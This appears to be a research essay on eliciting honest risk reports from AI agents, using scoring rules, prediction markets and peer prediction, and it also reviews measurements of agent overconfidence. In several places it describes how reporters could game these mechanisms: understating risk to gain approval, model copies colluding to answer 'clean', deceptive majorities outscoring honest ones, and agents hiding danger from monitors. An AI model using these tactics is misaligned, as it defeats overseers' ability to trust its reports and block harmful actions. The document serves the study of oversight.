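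With an AI agent, the overseer can plant scripts with known faults among the real requests and make those faults as common as the test requires. This would show whether the agent notices dangerous scripts and reports what it sees, but not whether a reported risk of one in a million is right. An agent that recognises the planted scripts could also be honest only about those.

### Asking for odds or comparisons

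Even an honest reporter may not have a stable belief to report. Morris writes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once someone asks about them.

A public survey linked to the 2022 tournament shows how large the effect can be. When 912 college graduates gave percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. A follow-up survey of the same group first gave examples of known chances, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and then asked people to fill in X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, or 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

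The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples people saw, so it doesn't show which mattered. Giving the same examples as percentages would help separate the two. Estimates from specialists and superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, might also shift less than the public's did.

*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, found that question format also affected estimates of less extreme probabilities. In some cases people gave lower estimates when asked how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche than when asked for a percentage chance. Asking about slopes rather than days made no significant difference. The answer slider accepted only whole numbers, so the study couldn't distinguish an estimate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

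*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found across five preregistered experiments that asking language models for several estimates instead of one did not uniformly reduce bias in their judgments.

Comparing risks may be easier than estimating their probabilities. Morris describes plans to ask forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, and to test the forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. The engineer could ask whether a script is more dangerous than one drawn at random from the firm's last 10,000 migrations, whose loss rate is on record.

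Morris notes that if forecasters cannot tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would have overseers treat the smaller figure as the larger. An operator would then gain nothing by reporting a risk below 0.001%, and an overseer whose approval threshold was lower than that would have to block every action.

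## What if the outcome becomes known late, or never?

Even when a harm is common enough to score, the overseer may wait years to learn whether it happened. For example, a migration could corrupt records that nobody will open until an audit in three years. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) notes that a proper rule stays proper if every score is multiplied by the same constant. So a reporter who values later money less still does best by being honest, but gains less from it. An operator that wants 20% more for each year of waiting values a dollar in three years at 58 cents. It gets its $50 from approval immediately, so the Brier stake needed to stop it from reporting a 2% risk as 1% rises from $500,000 to $864,000.

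The engineer should settle every score on the same date, whatever the outcome. Harm can surface at any time, but the engineer can only be sure there was none when the three years are over. If the engineer settles each case as soon as it is clear, the operator receives the scores for cases with harm earlier, so those scores count for more. In the extreme case where any loss shows up on the first day, this operator does best by reporting a 2% risk as 3.4%.

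### Deposits, and harms that stop the payment

An operator that owes a penalty in three years may refuse to pay it or may have closed by then. The engineer can instead take a deposit with each report and return whatever is left after scoring. After three years, an operator that runs 100 migrations a quarter would have 1,200 deposits outstanding. These would total $120,000 at $100 each, but $600 million at $500,000 each. A deposit also has no effect on an operator that expects to close before the refund is due, because it loses the money whatever it reports. Similarly, if a developer retires an AI model before the audit, the result comes too late to train the model.

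The incentive fails completely if the harm itself prevents payment, for example because a data loss would bankrupt the operator or because the harm is a catastrophe after which nobody settles scores. A reporter with belief p who reports r then expects

(1 − p) × (score for r if no harm occurs).

The report affects only the second factor, which is highest at r = 0 under any strictly proper rule. Reporting zero is therefore best for anyone who isn't certain that harm will occur. If the reward is 1 − r² without harm and nothing after harm, someone who believes the risk is 90% has an expected reward of 0.019 for reporting honestly and 0.1 for reporting zero.

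A small chance of payment after harm helps only a little. If payment always arrives when there is no harm but only 10% of the time when there is, someone who believes the risk is 2% does best by reporting 0.2%. An overseer who knows the 10% figure can correct for this by multiplying payments after harm by ten, but no multiplier works if the chance of payment is zero.

The overseer can collect the penalty for harm in advance and refund the excess if no harm occurs. If the maximum Brier penalty is $100, an operator that reports a 2% risk of data loss pays $96.04 upfront and gets $96 back if the data survives. An operator that reports zero pays $100 and gets $100 back. For an operator that believes the risk is 2%, the expected cost is $1.96 if it reports 2% and $2 if it reports zero. These are the same as under the ordinary Brier score, but the operator owes nothing more after harm. Confiscating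 a fixed deposit after harm would not encourage honest reports, because the operator would lose the same amount whatever it reported.

Delay distorts reports under this arrangement, so the refund has to include enough interest to make up for the wait. If the operator values the refund at only 95% of its face value, it does best by reporting a 2% risk as 6.9%.

### Runs that stop before the outcome is known

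An outcome can also be missing because the agent's run ended early, for instance when it reached a limit on steps or computing costs. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a way to score the estimates from such runs, which they call the Trajectory Proper Score. At each step t, the agent reports the probability Fₜ that its task will eventually succeed. If the run has T steps, the score is

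w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y),

where S is a strictly proper rule and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weights are positive and fixed in advance. By default they favour early steps, so a three-step run has weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An overseer interested in harm can let Y stand for harm instead.

Honesty is best at every step because each estimate gets its own proper score. Scoring the average of the estimates instead could reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent honestly reports 50% at the first step, then learns something that raises its belief to 70%. If it reports 70%, the average is only 60%. By exaggerating to 90%, it makes the average match its belief and gets a better expected score.

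For an unfinished run, Raghu and colleagues use the probability q that it would have succeeded if it had continued. The score for each estimate is then q times its score for success plus (1 − q) times its score for failure. The evaluator can estimate q by resuming several copies of the run from the point where it stopped. The estimates of q can be noisy, as long as they are right on average given what the agent knew at each step.

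If unfinished runs can't be resumed, a cruder version counts them all as failures. The agent then scores best by reporting its probability of succeeding before the limit, which is lower than its probability of ever succeeding. For harm, the equivalent shortcut is to count every unfinished run as harmless. If the risk of harm is 2% and half of that risk falls after the limit, the agent scores best by reporting 1%.

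The method assumes that, once the record of a run is taken into account, whether the run was stopped is unrelated to its outcome. A fixed step limit plausibly satisfies this assumption, but a monitor that stops agents because they look risky does not. Suppose 1,000 migrations have identical logs halfway through, but 900 have a 1% risk of data loss and 100 have an 11% risk, for an average of 2%. The monitor detects the dangerous 100 from network traffic missing from the logs and stops them. Of the runs that finish, 1% lose data. If the engineer assumes the same rate for the stopped runs, an agent with access only to the logs scores best by reporting 1%, half the true average risk.

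If a monitor that reads only the logs stops every run with a certain warning sign, the engineer has no finished runs with that sign to compare the stopped ones with. The engineer could resume the stopped runs in a sandbox or let a known random fraction continue, but both options have the same drawbacks as for actions that never start.

Raghu and colleagues tested the score, using the log rule, on runs by Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. On Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents, the model succeeded in 44% of 201 finished runs, but its stated confidence was mostly 90%, 95% or 100%. It scored −6.35, worse than the −0.69 it would have received for reporting 44% every time. Rescaling its confidence to between 33% and 47% improved the score to −0.68. A standard measure of how well its confidence separated successes from failures, on which 0.5 is chance, barely changed, from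 0.62 to 0.61. The rescaling corrected the model's overconfidence, but its estimates were still hardly more useful than the average success rate.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 163 of 500 runs finished, 145 reached the 30-step limit, and 192 ended because the model produced malformed output. Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192 because malformed output suggests that the agent was struggling, which makes the stopping itself evidence about the likely outcome. The runs that reached the limit were three times as long as the finished ones, but the model's average confidence in the two groups differed by less than one percentage point. Its rescaled confidence scored −0.816 on the finished runs alone and −0.657 when the 145 runs that reached the limit were counted as failures. This improvement doesn't show better forecasting, since it depends on assuming that all 145 would have failed.

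The assumption that stopped runs would have failed was wrong for many runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering test with a seven-step limit. Raghu and colleagues resumed 87 stopped runs about nine times each, and on average 24% of the continuations succeeded. About two-thirds of the runs never succeeded, while 23% succeeded more than half the time. Using these success rates instead of assuming failure lowered the score from −0.469 to −0.574.

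### Markets that settle on their own last report

Some outcomes never become known. If a customer leaves after a migration, nobody may ever find out whether corrupted records were the reason. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose to pay reporters without an outcome by using the last report in a sequence as a substitute for the truth. Reporters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and make one report each. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last reporter has seen the most, so the last report, r, should be the best informed. Someone who changed the forecast from q′ to q receives

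r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

This is the expected improvement in log score if r is the true probability of harm. The last k reporters receive a flat fee instead.

Suppose the forecast starts at 10%. The first reporter raises it to 20%, the second lowers it to 15%, and the market closes at 30%. If a unit of log score is worth $100, the first reporter earns $12.55 and the second loses $4.39.

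When everyone is honest and believes the others, a reporter's expectation of the last report equals their own current belief, because they can't predict which way later evidence will move it. The payment then rewards them for reporting that belief. But a reporter can earn more by lying if the lie changes the last report. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first reporter's evidence could lead to a belief of either 49% or 99%, and the second and last reporter has almost no evidence of their own. If the first reporter believes 49% and says so, the last report is also about 49%, and the first reporter's log score against it is −0.693. If they say 99% instead, the second reporter believes and repeats it, and the first reporter's score rises to −0.055.

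More independent evidence removes the incentive to lie. Suppose 20 more people report after the first, each with a separate test that is right 80% of the time. The last report will then almost always be close to the truth, whatever the first person said. Claiming 99% now has an expected score of about −2.3, while an honest report still has an expected score of −0.693.

Because the market closes at random, reporters can't tell when they are near the end, where a lie would have the most influence. Those who are near the end get the flat fee, so lying earns them nothing. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report and the last 20 reporters get the fee, the market lasts 100 reports on average, and each report has an 82% chance of being scored.

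Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if reporters are rational, indifferent to risk, and share the same starting beliefs. They also assume that everyone has some evidence, that nobody's evidence is conclusive, and that one person's errors don't predict another's. By their formula, keeping a lie from shifting the expected last report by more than one percentage point takes about 20 later reports if everyone has a test that is right 80% of the time, and about 460 if the tests are right 55% of the time.

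Independent reports will be hard to get from AI reporters. Copies of one model share its faults, so the market could reward them for agreeing that a dangerous script is safe. Limiting each participant to one report is also difficult if an operator can open several accounts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda for markets that also elicit traders' reasons, describes several designs that failed because a trader could use a second, fake account.

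Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but another is for everyone to repeat the opening forecast, since nobody can then gain by deviating. Reporters earn nothing this way, so honest reporting should be more attractive, but operators who want approval might repeat a low number even without payment. Scoring each report against the one a fixed number of places later would pay reporters sooner, but it creates a worse equilibrium in which reports alternate between 0% and 100% and the payments have no limit. Srinivasan and colleagues consider empirical tests the most important next step.

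*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a version with play money, in which a random draw settles the bets using the final price as the probability. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) settle the question on evidence that traders submit instead of the last belief. Their main example is a market on which language model is better at a task, with test questions as the evidence. Once traders have submitted a set number of items, the market chooses an answer at random, favouring the one with more support. If the market needs 1,000 items, a trader who withholds one that hurts their bet changes an answer's share of support by at most a thousandth. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain only a little by withholding evidence or misreporting beliefs.

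For a migration, the evidence could be test runs of the script. An overseer could inspect these directly, though they would reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

### Reporters who hold information back

In a self-resolving market, each person reports once, but an operator may report on the same deployment every month. If reporters update a shared forecast and are paid for how much they improve it, someone who will report again may gain by staying silent at first.

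In Ban's example, an expert and the public try to predict a number x that will become known on Wednesday. Each clue equals x plus or minus the same unknown error, with equal probability, so two different clues reveal x exactly. The expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert shares the first clue, the public has a 50% chance of knowing x on Monday. If the expert stays silent, the three clues have a 75% chance of revealing x on Tuesday, when the expert can announce it and collect the reward. Under the log score, the reward for naming x exactly is large enough that the expert does better by staying silent.

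More generally, Ban shows that when one reporter speaks both before and after another, the first report can't change their total reward. The first reporter therefore does best by minimising what the second can earn, which may mean staying silent or misleading the second reporter. When the reporters' evidence follows a normal distribution, the log score still encourages prompt honesty unless the evidence is too strongly correlated, but the Brier score never does.

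Ban compares three remedies. Paying everyone the score of the final forecast makes honest reporting the best strategy, but it gives nobody a reason to report early and also pays people who contribute nothing. Paying each person only their lowest score discourages second reports, so later evidence stays private. Ban prefers the third remedy, which multiplies each report's score by a factor that falls over time. Unlike a delay that reduces all payments equally, this gives reporters a reason to report early. For normally distributed evidence, it restores the incentive to report promptly and honestly unless the correlation is perfect.

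The factor may have to fall steeply. Suppose two reporters have equally precise evidence with a correlation of −0.8, and no useful information was public beforehand. Their errors tend to cancel, so whoever combines their evidence gains a lot. Under Ban's formula for the log score, an early report must count at least 2.5 times as much as a late one for prompt, honest reporting to be the best strategy. Ban suggests reducing the factor with each new report rather than each day, because the temptation to mislead is greatest just after news reaches everyone, when many people revise their forecasts at once.

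## Can reporters be checked against one another instead of against the outcome?

Even if nobody will ever learn whether a migration corrupted records, the overseer can compare different reporters' accounts of it. Rewarding reporters for agreeing doesn't work, because each then says what they expect the others to say. Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast of someone else's report and scores that forecast. This resembles scoring a report against a later, better-informed one, except that everyone can report at once.

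### How one report predicts another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for product reviews and other ratings that nobody can verify. Their numerical example also applies to migration scripts. Suppose half of the scripts are faulty, and a reviewer finds no problem in 85% of the sound scripts and 45% of the faulty ones. Two reviewers read the same script separately, and each reports "clean" or "problem".

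What one reviewer finds is evidence about what the other will say. A reviewer who found no problem should expect the other to say "clean" with a probability of 71%. For one who found a problem, the figure is 54%. The engineer does this calculation for them, treats each report as the matching forecast, and gives it a log score. For a reviewer who found a problem, the scores are:

| Report | Implied forecast of "clean" | Score if the other says "clean" | Score if the other says "problem" | Expected score |
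|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Problem" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Clean" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

A reviewer who finds a problem does better by reporting it, as long as the other reviewer is honest. If the engineer simply paid for agreement, this reviewer would say "clean", because the other reviewer is still more likely than not to say "clean". Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under any strictly proper scoring rule, provided that different findings lead a reviewer to expect different reports from the other.

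The reviewers report what they found, and the engineer has to turn their reports into a risk estimate. One report of a problem means a 79% chance that the script is faulty, and two mean 93%. But these figures, like the forecasts in the table, depend on knowing how common faults are and how often reviewers miss them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these from past ratings. If a reviewer knows something relevant that the engineer's calculation leaves out, honest reporting may no longer be the reviewer's best strategy, so Miller and colleagues would let reviewers report that information as well.

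Real faults are usually much rarer. Suppose 1% of scripts are faulty, and reviewers flag 80% of the faulty scripts and 2% of the sound ones. If a unit of log score is worth $100, a reviewer who finds a problem and hides it loses about $40 on average. A unit would have to be worth about $126 for that loss to outweigh a $50 gain from approval. That is far less than the $500,000 Brier stake needed to stop a 2% risk from being reported as 1%, partly because hiding a problem is a much bigger lie than understating a risk by one percentage point.

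Reviewers have a weaker incentive to inspect the script at all. Only 2.8% of inspections find anything, so reading the script earns an average of $1.11 more than reporting "clean" unread. If an inspection costs the reviewer $5, a unit has to be worth more than $450 to make reading worthwhile. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always covers the cost of effort, again assuming the other reviewers do their job.

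### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the overseer to know these probabilities. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k receives

ln(xₖ/yₖ) + α[x₁ ln(p₁/x₁) + … + xₘ ln(pₘ/xₘ)].

The x's are the actual shares for the m answers, the p's are this respondent's predicted shares, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. The second, with a positive weight α, rewards accurate predictions.

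Suppose an overseer asks 100 security engineers whether an agent has more than a 1% chance of losing customer data within a year. Thirty say yes and predict that 35% will say yes. Seventy say no and predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 19.3% for "yes" and 78.4% for "no". With α = 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
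|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 0.439 | −0.006 | 0.433 |
| No | 70% | −0.114 | −0.072 | −0.186 |

The minority scores better because its answer was more common than predicted. Answering honestly improves a person's expected score because their own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% should expect that belief to be more common than people who don't hold it would, so they should expect others to underestimate how common their true answer is.

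This argument requires respondents to share prior beliefs and differ only in their evidence. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out that the original proof also needs an unlimited number of respondents, or at least a large number in a modified version. They add that it shows only that respondents earn at least as much in the honest equilibrium as in others, so many equilibria might pay the same. Later versions work with small groups, although one handles only yes-or-no questions.

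The assumption that reporters share a prior is doubtful for the largest risks. If the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 existential-risk tournament had differed only in their evidence, four months of discussion should have brought them closer, but their views barely changed. This matters for policy because one proposal would set AI developers' fees by survey.

### Agreeing to say "clean"

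Under the original method, reviewers can score higher by ignoring the scripts. In the first example, two honest reviewers each score −0.63 on average. If both always say "clean", each scores −0.34, and neither can gain by being the only one to switch to "problem". Always saying "problem" is also an equilibrium, but each reviewer then scores only −0.78. So the highest-scoring agreement, always saying "clean", is also the one that an operator seeking approval would choose.

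*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) works out every equilibrium of peer prediction for questions with two possible answers. There are between seven and nine, including honest reporting, two in which everyone always gives the same answer, and several in which reporters answer partly at random. Honest reporting typically isn't the equilibrium that pays the most.

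They also found a way to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium. The overseer first chooses a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which answers depend on what reporters found. The overseer then fines a reporter whenever all the other reporters give the same answer. Reporters can't affect their own fines, so the fines don't change which answer is best for each of them, but they make it unprofitable for the group to give the same answer regardless of what they found. The proof requires enough reporters and excludes cases where both findings are equally likely beforehand. With only two reporters, no such method can make honesty pay the most.

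The fine works badly when harm is rare because honest reviewers then usually agree. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 reporters are enough if the share who would find a problem is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 90%. In the example where 1% of scripts are faulty, a reviewer in an honest group of 30 faces a 55% chance that the other 29 all say "clean", so the engineer would fine honest groups most of the time.

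Kong and colleagues also describe an experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. But Danz and colleagues found a similar effect with lottery payments, where seeing the incentives made people less honest.

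### Comparing answers across many scripts

An overseer with many similar questions can detect when reporters agree without having examined them. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose rewarding two people for agreeing on the same task, minus the agreement expected if they had answered blindly. In a simple version, two reviewers earn a point if they agree on the same script and lose a point if one's answer on that script matches the other's answer on a different script.

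If both reviewers always say "clean", they earn one point and lose one, so they score zero. With 1% of scripts faulty, honest reviewers agree on 95.8% of shared scripts and would match on 94.6% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.012 points on average, slightly more than by always saying "clean".

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to more than two possible answers. Under its method, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and answering without looking at the question always pays less. The overseer can learn the necessary statistics from the reports. With enough questions, the payments in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) make honesty a reporter's best strategy whatever the others do.

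These payments depend on how much one set of answers reveals about another. If everyone swaps the words "clean" and "problem", their answers reveal just as much, so the payments stay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, when the overseer doesn't know the prior, honesty can't always pay strictly more than such relabelling. They consider relabelling unnatural and risky for people because it takes extreme coordination.

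An operator would gain nothing by having its agents swap the two words, since the safe scripts would be blocked. But it could gain by having them all halve their risk estimates, because every script with a risk between 1% and 2% would then pass the engineer's threshold. Halving loses no information, since anyone who knows about it can double the numbers again, so a payment based only on how much the reports reveal about one another would stay the same. The engineer needs some real outcomes to detect the halving.

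Reviewers can also agree on something irrelevant. If two reviewers flag every script longer than 500 lines, their reports always match on the same script and match much less often on different scripts, so they earn more than reviewers who look for faults. An occasional trusted inspection would expose them. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) considered paying people for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on randomly selected tasks and giving them a fixed reward for the rest. This gave stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction methods and used the trusted evaluator less.

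When faults are rare, the engineer should score a flag as a forecast instead of paying for a match. In the example where 1% of scripts are faulty, only 29% of flagged scripts are actually faulty, so a reviewer paid to match a perfect inspection would never flag anything.

### Correcting an unreliable reference

A trusted inspection can be wrong. Suppose an audit misses 20% of data losses and reports a loss in 2% of the cases where there was none. If a script has a 2% risk of losing data, the audit will report a loss 3.6% of the time, so an ordinary Brier score based on the audit rewards an estimate of 3.6% instead of 2%.

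Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct the score for these errors. Let a be the false-alarm rate and b the rate of missed losses. Let L be the ordinary penalty after a loss and N the ordinary penalty after no loss. The corrected penalty is

[(1 − a)L − bN] / (1 − a − b) if the audit reports a loss, and

[(1 − b)N − aL] / (1 − a − b) if it doesn't.

Averaged over the audit's errors, this penalty equals the one a perfect audit would give. For a report of 2%, it is 1.207 if the audit records a loss and −0.024 if it doesn't. As under the ordinary Brier score, a reporter who believes the risk is 2% expects the lowest penalty, 0.0196, by reporting 2%.

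When harm is rare, the correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 1% but the engineer assumes 2%, the best report for a 2% risk becomes 0.7%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the script passes. To be useful near that threshold, the correction needs a false-alarm rate that is accurate to a small fraction of a percentage point.

Without an audit, the engineer can check each reporter against the others' answers, using error rates estimated from many questions. This works only if the reporters' mistakes are independent given the truth. If they all overlook the same kind of fault, the engineer will mistake their agreement for accuracy.

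### Collusion among people and among copies

Even when the outcome is known, reporters who talk to one another can gain at the overseer's expense. *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four people who estimate an event's probability at 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Each receives one dollar minus their Brier penalty. If they report honestly, they receive $3.22 in total if the event happens and $2.42 if it doesn't. If they all report their average, 0.6, they receive $3.36 or $2.56, a gain of 14 cents either way, which they can share.

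The gain equals the sum of the squared differences between the reporters' beliefs and their average, so reporters who disagree more gain more. An overseer who wants only the average loses just the 14 cents, but one who wants to know whether anyone sees a serious danger loses the most useful report. If three reviewers put a script's risk at 0.2% and a fourth puts it at 3%, all four can report 0.9%, and the script passes without anyone investigating the fourth reviewer's concern.

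Freeman and colleagues cite a proof that similar collusion is possible under every ordinary scoring rule. They describe two payment schemes that prevent it. The first is strictly proper, but it requires reports to stay at least a fixed distance ε from 0 and 1. It raises the difference between the sum of the n reports and n/2 to a power above (n + 2)/(2ε). With four reporters limited to the range from 1% to 99%, the power has to exceed 300. Honest reporters whose estimates average 25% would then expect to be paid about 10⁸⁸ times less than those whose estimates average 1%. The second scheme has no such limits, but honesty is only weakly best, so some lies don't reduce the reporter's expected payment.

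Miller and colleagues suggest choosing at random who is compared with whom, after the reports are in. They also describe payments that always add up to zero, so that the whole group can't profit from colluding. These measures help against people who collude for the payments, but not if everyone in the group wants the migration approved.

Copies of one AI model are harder to keep apart, and peer-based payments can reward them for their shared mistakes. In the example with 1% of scripts faulty, two independent reviewers earn 0.012 points per comparison under the simple version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's method. Two copies that each flag scripts as often as those reviewers, but always flag the same ones as each other, earn 0.054. An engineer who chose reviewers by their peer scores would prefer the copies, although the second copy adds no information.

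Copies also don't need to exchange messages to coordinate. If one copy can work out that answering "clean" gives everyone the highest score, the others can reach the same conclusion from the same prompt. Training makes coordination easier. An equilibrium is stable because no reporter gains by changing strategy alone, but an update to a shared model changes every copy's strategy at once. Training that rewards the copies' combined score under the original method could therefore move them all from honesty to "clean".

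Using models from several developers makes shared mistakes less likely, but models trained on similar data may still overlook the same faults. The overseer can measure this by planting faults and checking how often the models miss the same ones.

### A test with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert saw is scored by the increase in the log of that probability. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict the other models' answers, and nobody needs to know the correct answer to calculate the score.

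For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. They first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The scores came from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of the answers worked less well.

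Peer prediction also did better than direct judging when the models were much larger than the evaluator. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times the evaluator's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the answer it sees, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. The pattern also held for models from different families and for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

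The scores are noisy for individual questions. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest one scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. The correlation between average peer score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Estimating the risk of an unfamiliar action may have more in common with the humanities and general knowledge than with mathematics.

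The collusion test matters most when the reporters are copies of one model. Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert, and varied how many copies they told to deceive. A single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies. Once at least half were deceivers, deception scored better than honesty. A 360-million-parameter expert was less vulnerable to this, but gave mixed results when deceivers outnumbered honest copies three to one. The paper's theorems cover a model that deceives alone and don't rule out collusion.

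The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. Qiu and colleagues could also check the method against the questions' correct answers, and no model had to estimate the risk of its own actions. If an operator that wants approval supplies all the agents reviewing a migration, the relevant case is the one with a deceptive majority.

### Forecasters who predict other forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a simpler method, called reciprocal scoring, for risks that take decades to resolve. The organiser randomly divides forecasters with strong records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Forecasters get feedback within days, even on a question about 2050.

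The method relies on careful forecasters treating the truth as their best guide to what other careful forecasters will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that teams could instead collude or settle on an easy guess, and they want ground rules that make this impractical. They call such scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they help to predict real outcomes. They report that, on short-range questions, accuracy in predicting other forecasters' answers has correlated with accuracy in predicting events.

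The 2022 tournament shows how this can fail. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-range forecasts with the outcomes. On four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, while specialists had given about 25%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters, whose records would have qualified them for a reciprocal-scoring team, underestimated it more.

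A superforecaster who expected faster progress, but knew that most others didn't, would have earned the best reciprocal score by predicting the others' low median. A reviewer who sees a danger that the others are likely to miss has the same incentive to match them. Miller and colleagues' method avoids this by asking what the reviewer found and calculating the forecast separately, but that calculation needs a history of similar cases, which doesn't exist for an unprecedented risk.

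## Do today's AI agents know, and say, how risky their actions are?

The mechanisms described so far assume that the coding agent has a belief about how risky its migration is, and try to get the agent to report it. Real agents can fail in three ways. The agent may not know that the script has a 2% chance of destroying data. It may have noticed signs of danger that affect its choices but not the number it reports. Or it may call the script dangerous when asked, and run it anyway. Rewarding honesty mainly helps in the second case, where the report leaves out something the agent knows. An agent that doesn't know the risk needs better information or training, and if an agent ignores a risk it has named, someone else has to block the script.

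### How well agents predict their own success

The most detailed measurements are of agents' predictions of success rather than harm. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the first would succeed. It made estimates before the work began (when it could read the code but not run it), at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished change.

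| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

After the work, all three models greatly overestimated their success. Gemini's estimates were even higher before the work, averaging 99%. A forecaster who always says 77% when the success rate is 22% would have an average Brier penalty of 0.47, compared with 0.25 for one who always says 50%. Large overestimates were also more common than large underestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of those for solved tasks put it below 30%.

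Estimates fell about as much during successful runs as during failed ones, so a drop did not reliably signal trouble. Claude's confidence dropped by an average of 46 percentage points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. An engineer who stopped runs when confidence fell would therefore stop runs that were going to succeed as readily as runs that were going to fail.

Seeing the finished work didn't help much either. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 0.5. Estimates made before the work scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. Those made afterwards scored 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but all three models scored lower afterwards.

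This may be because plausible code distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In a task on the web browser qutebrowser, the first estimate of success was 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that the agent had no way to look up. After reviewing a tidy-looking patch, the agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. The share of failed tasks that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on solved and failed tasks, so it became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. A formula fitted to past results corrected GPT's average much better than asking it to look for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that these two reviewers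 found real faults, although the differences could also be due to chance.

These results look more like ignorance than concealment. The estimating agents had nothing obvious to gain from giving a high estimate, and the bug-hunting reviewers took almost twice as many steps, so anything extra they learned probably came from investigating more. But this experiment can't rule out that training left the models with a habit of sounding confident.

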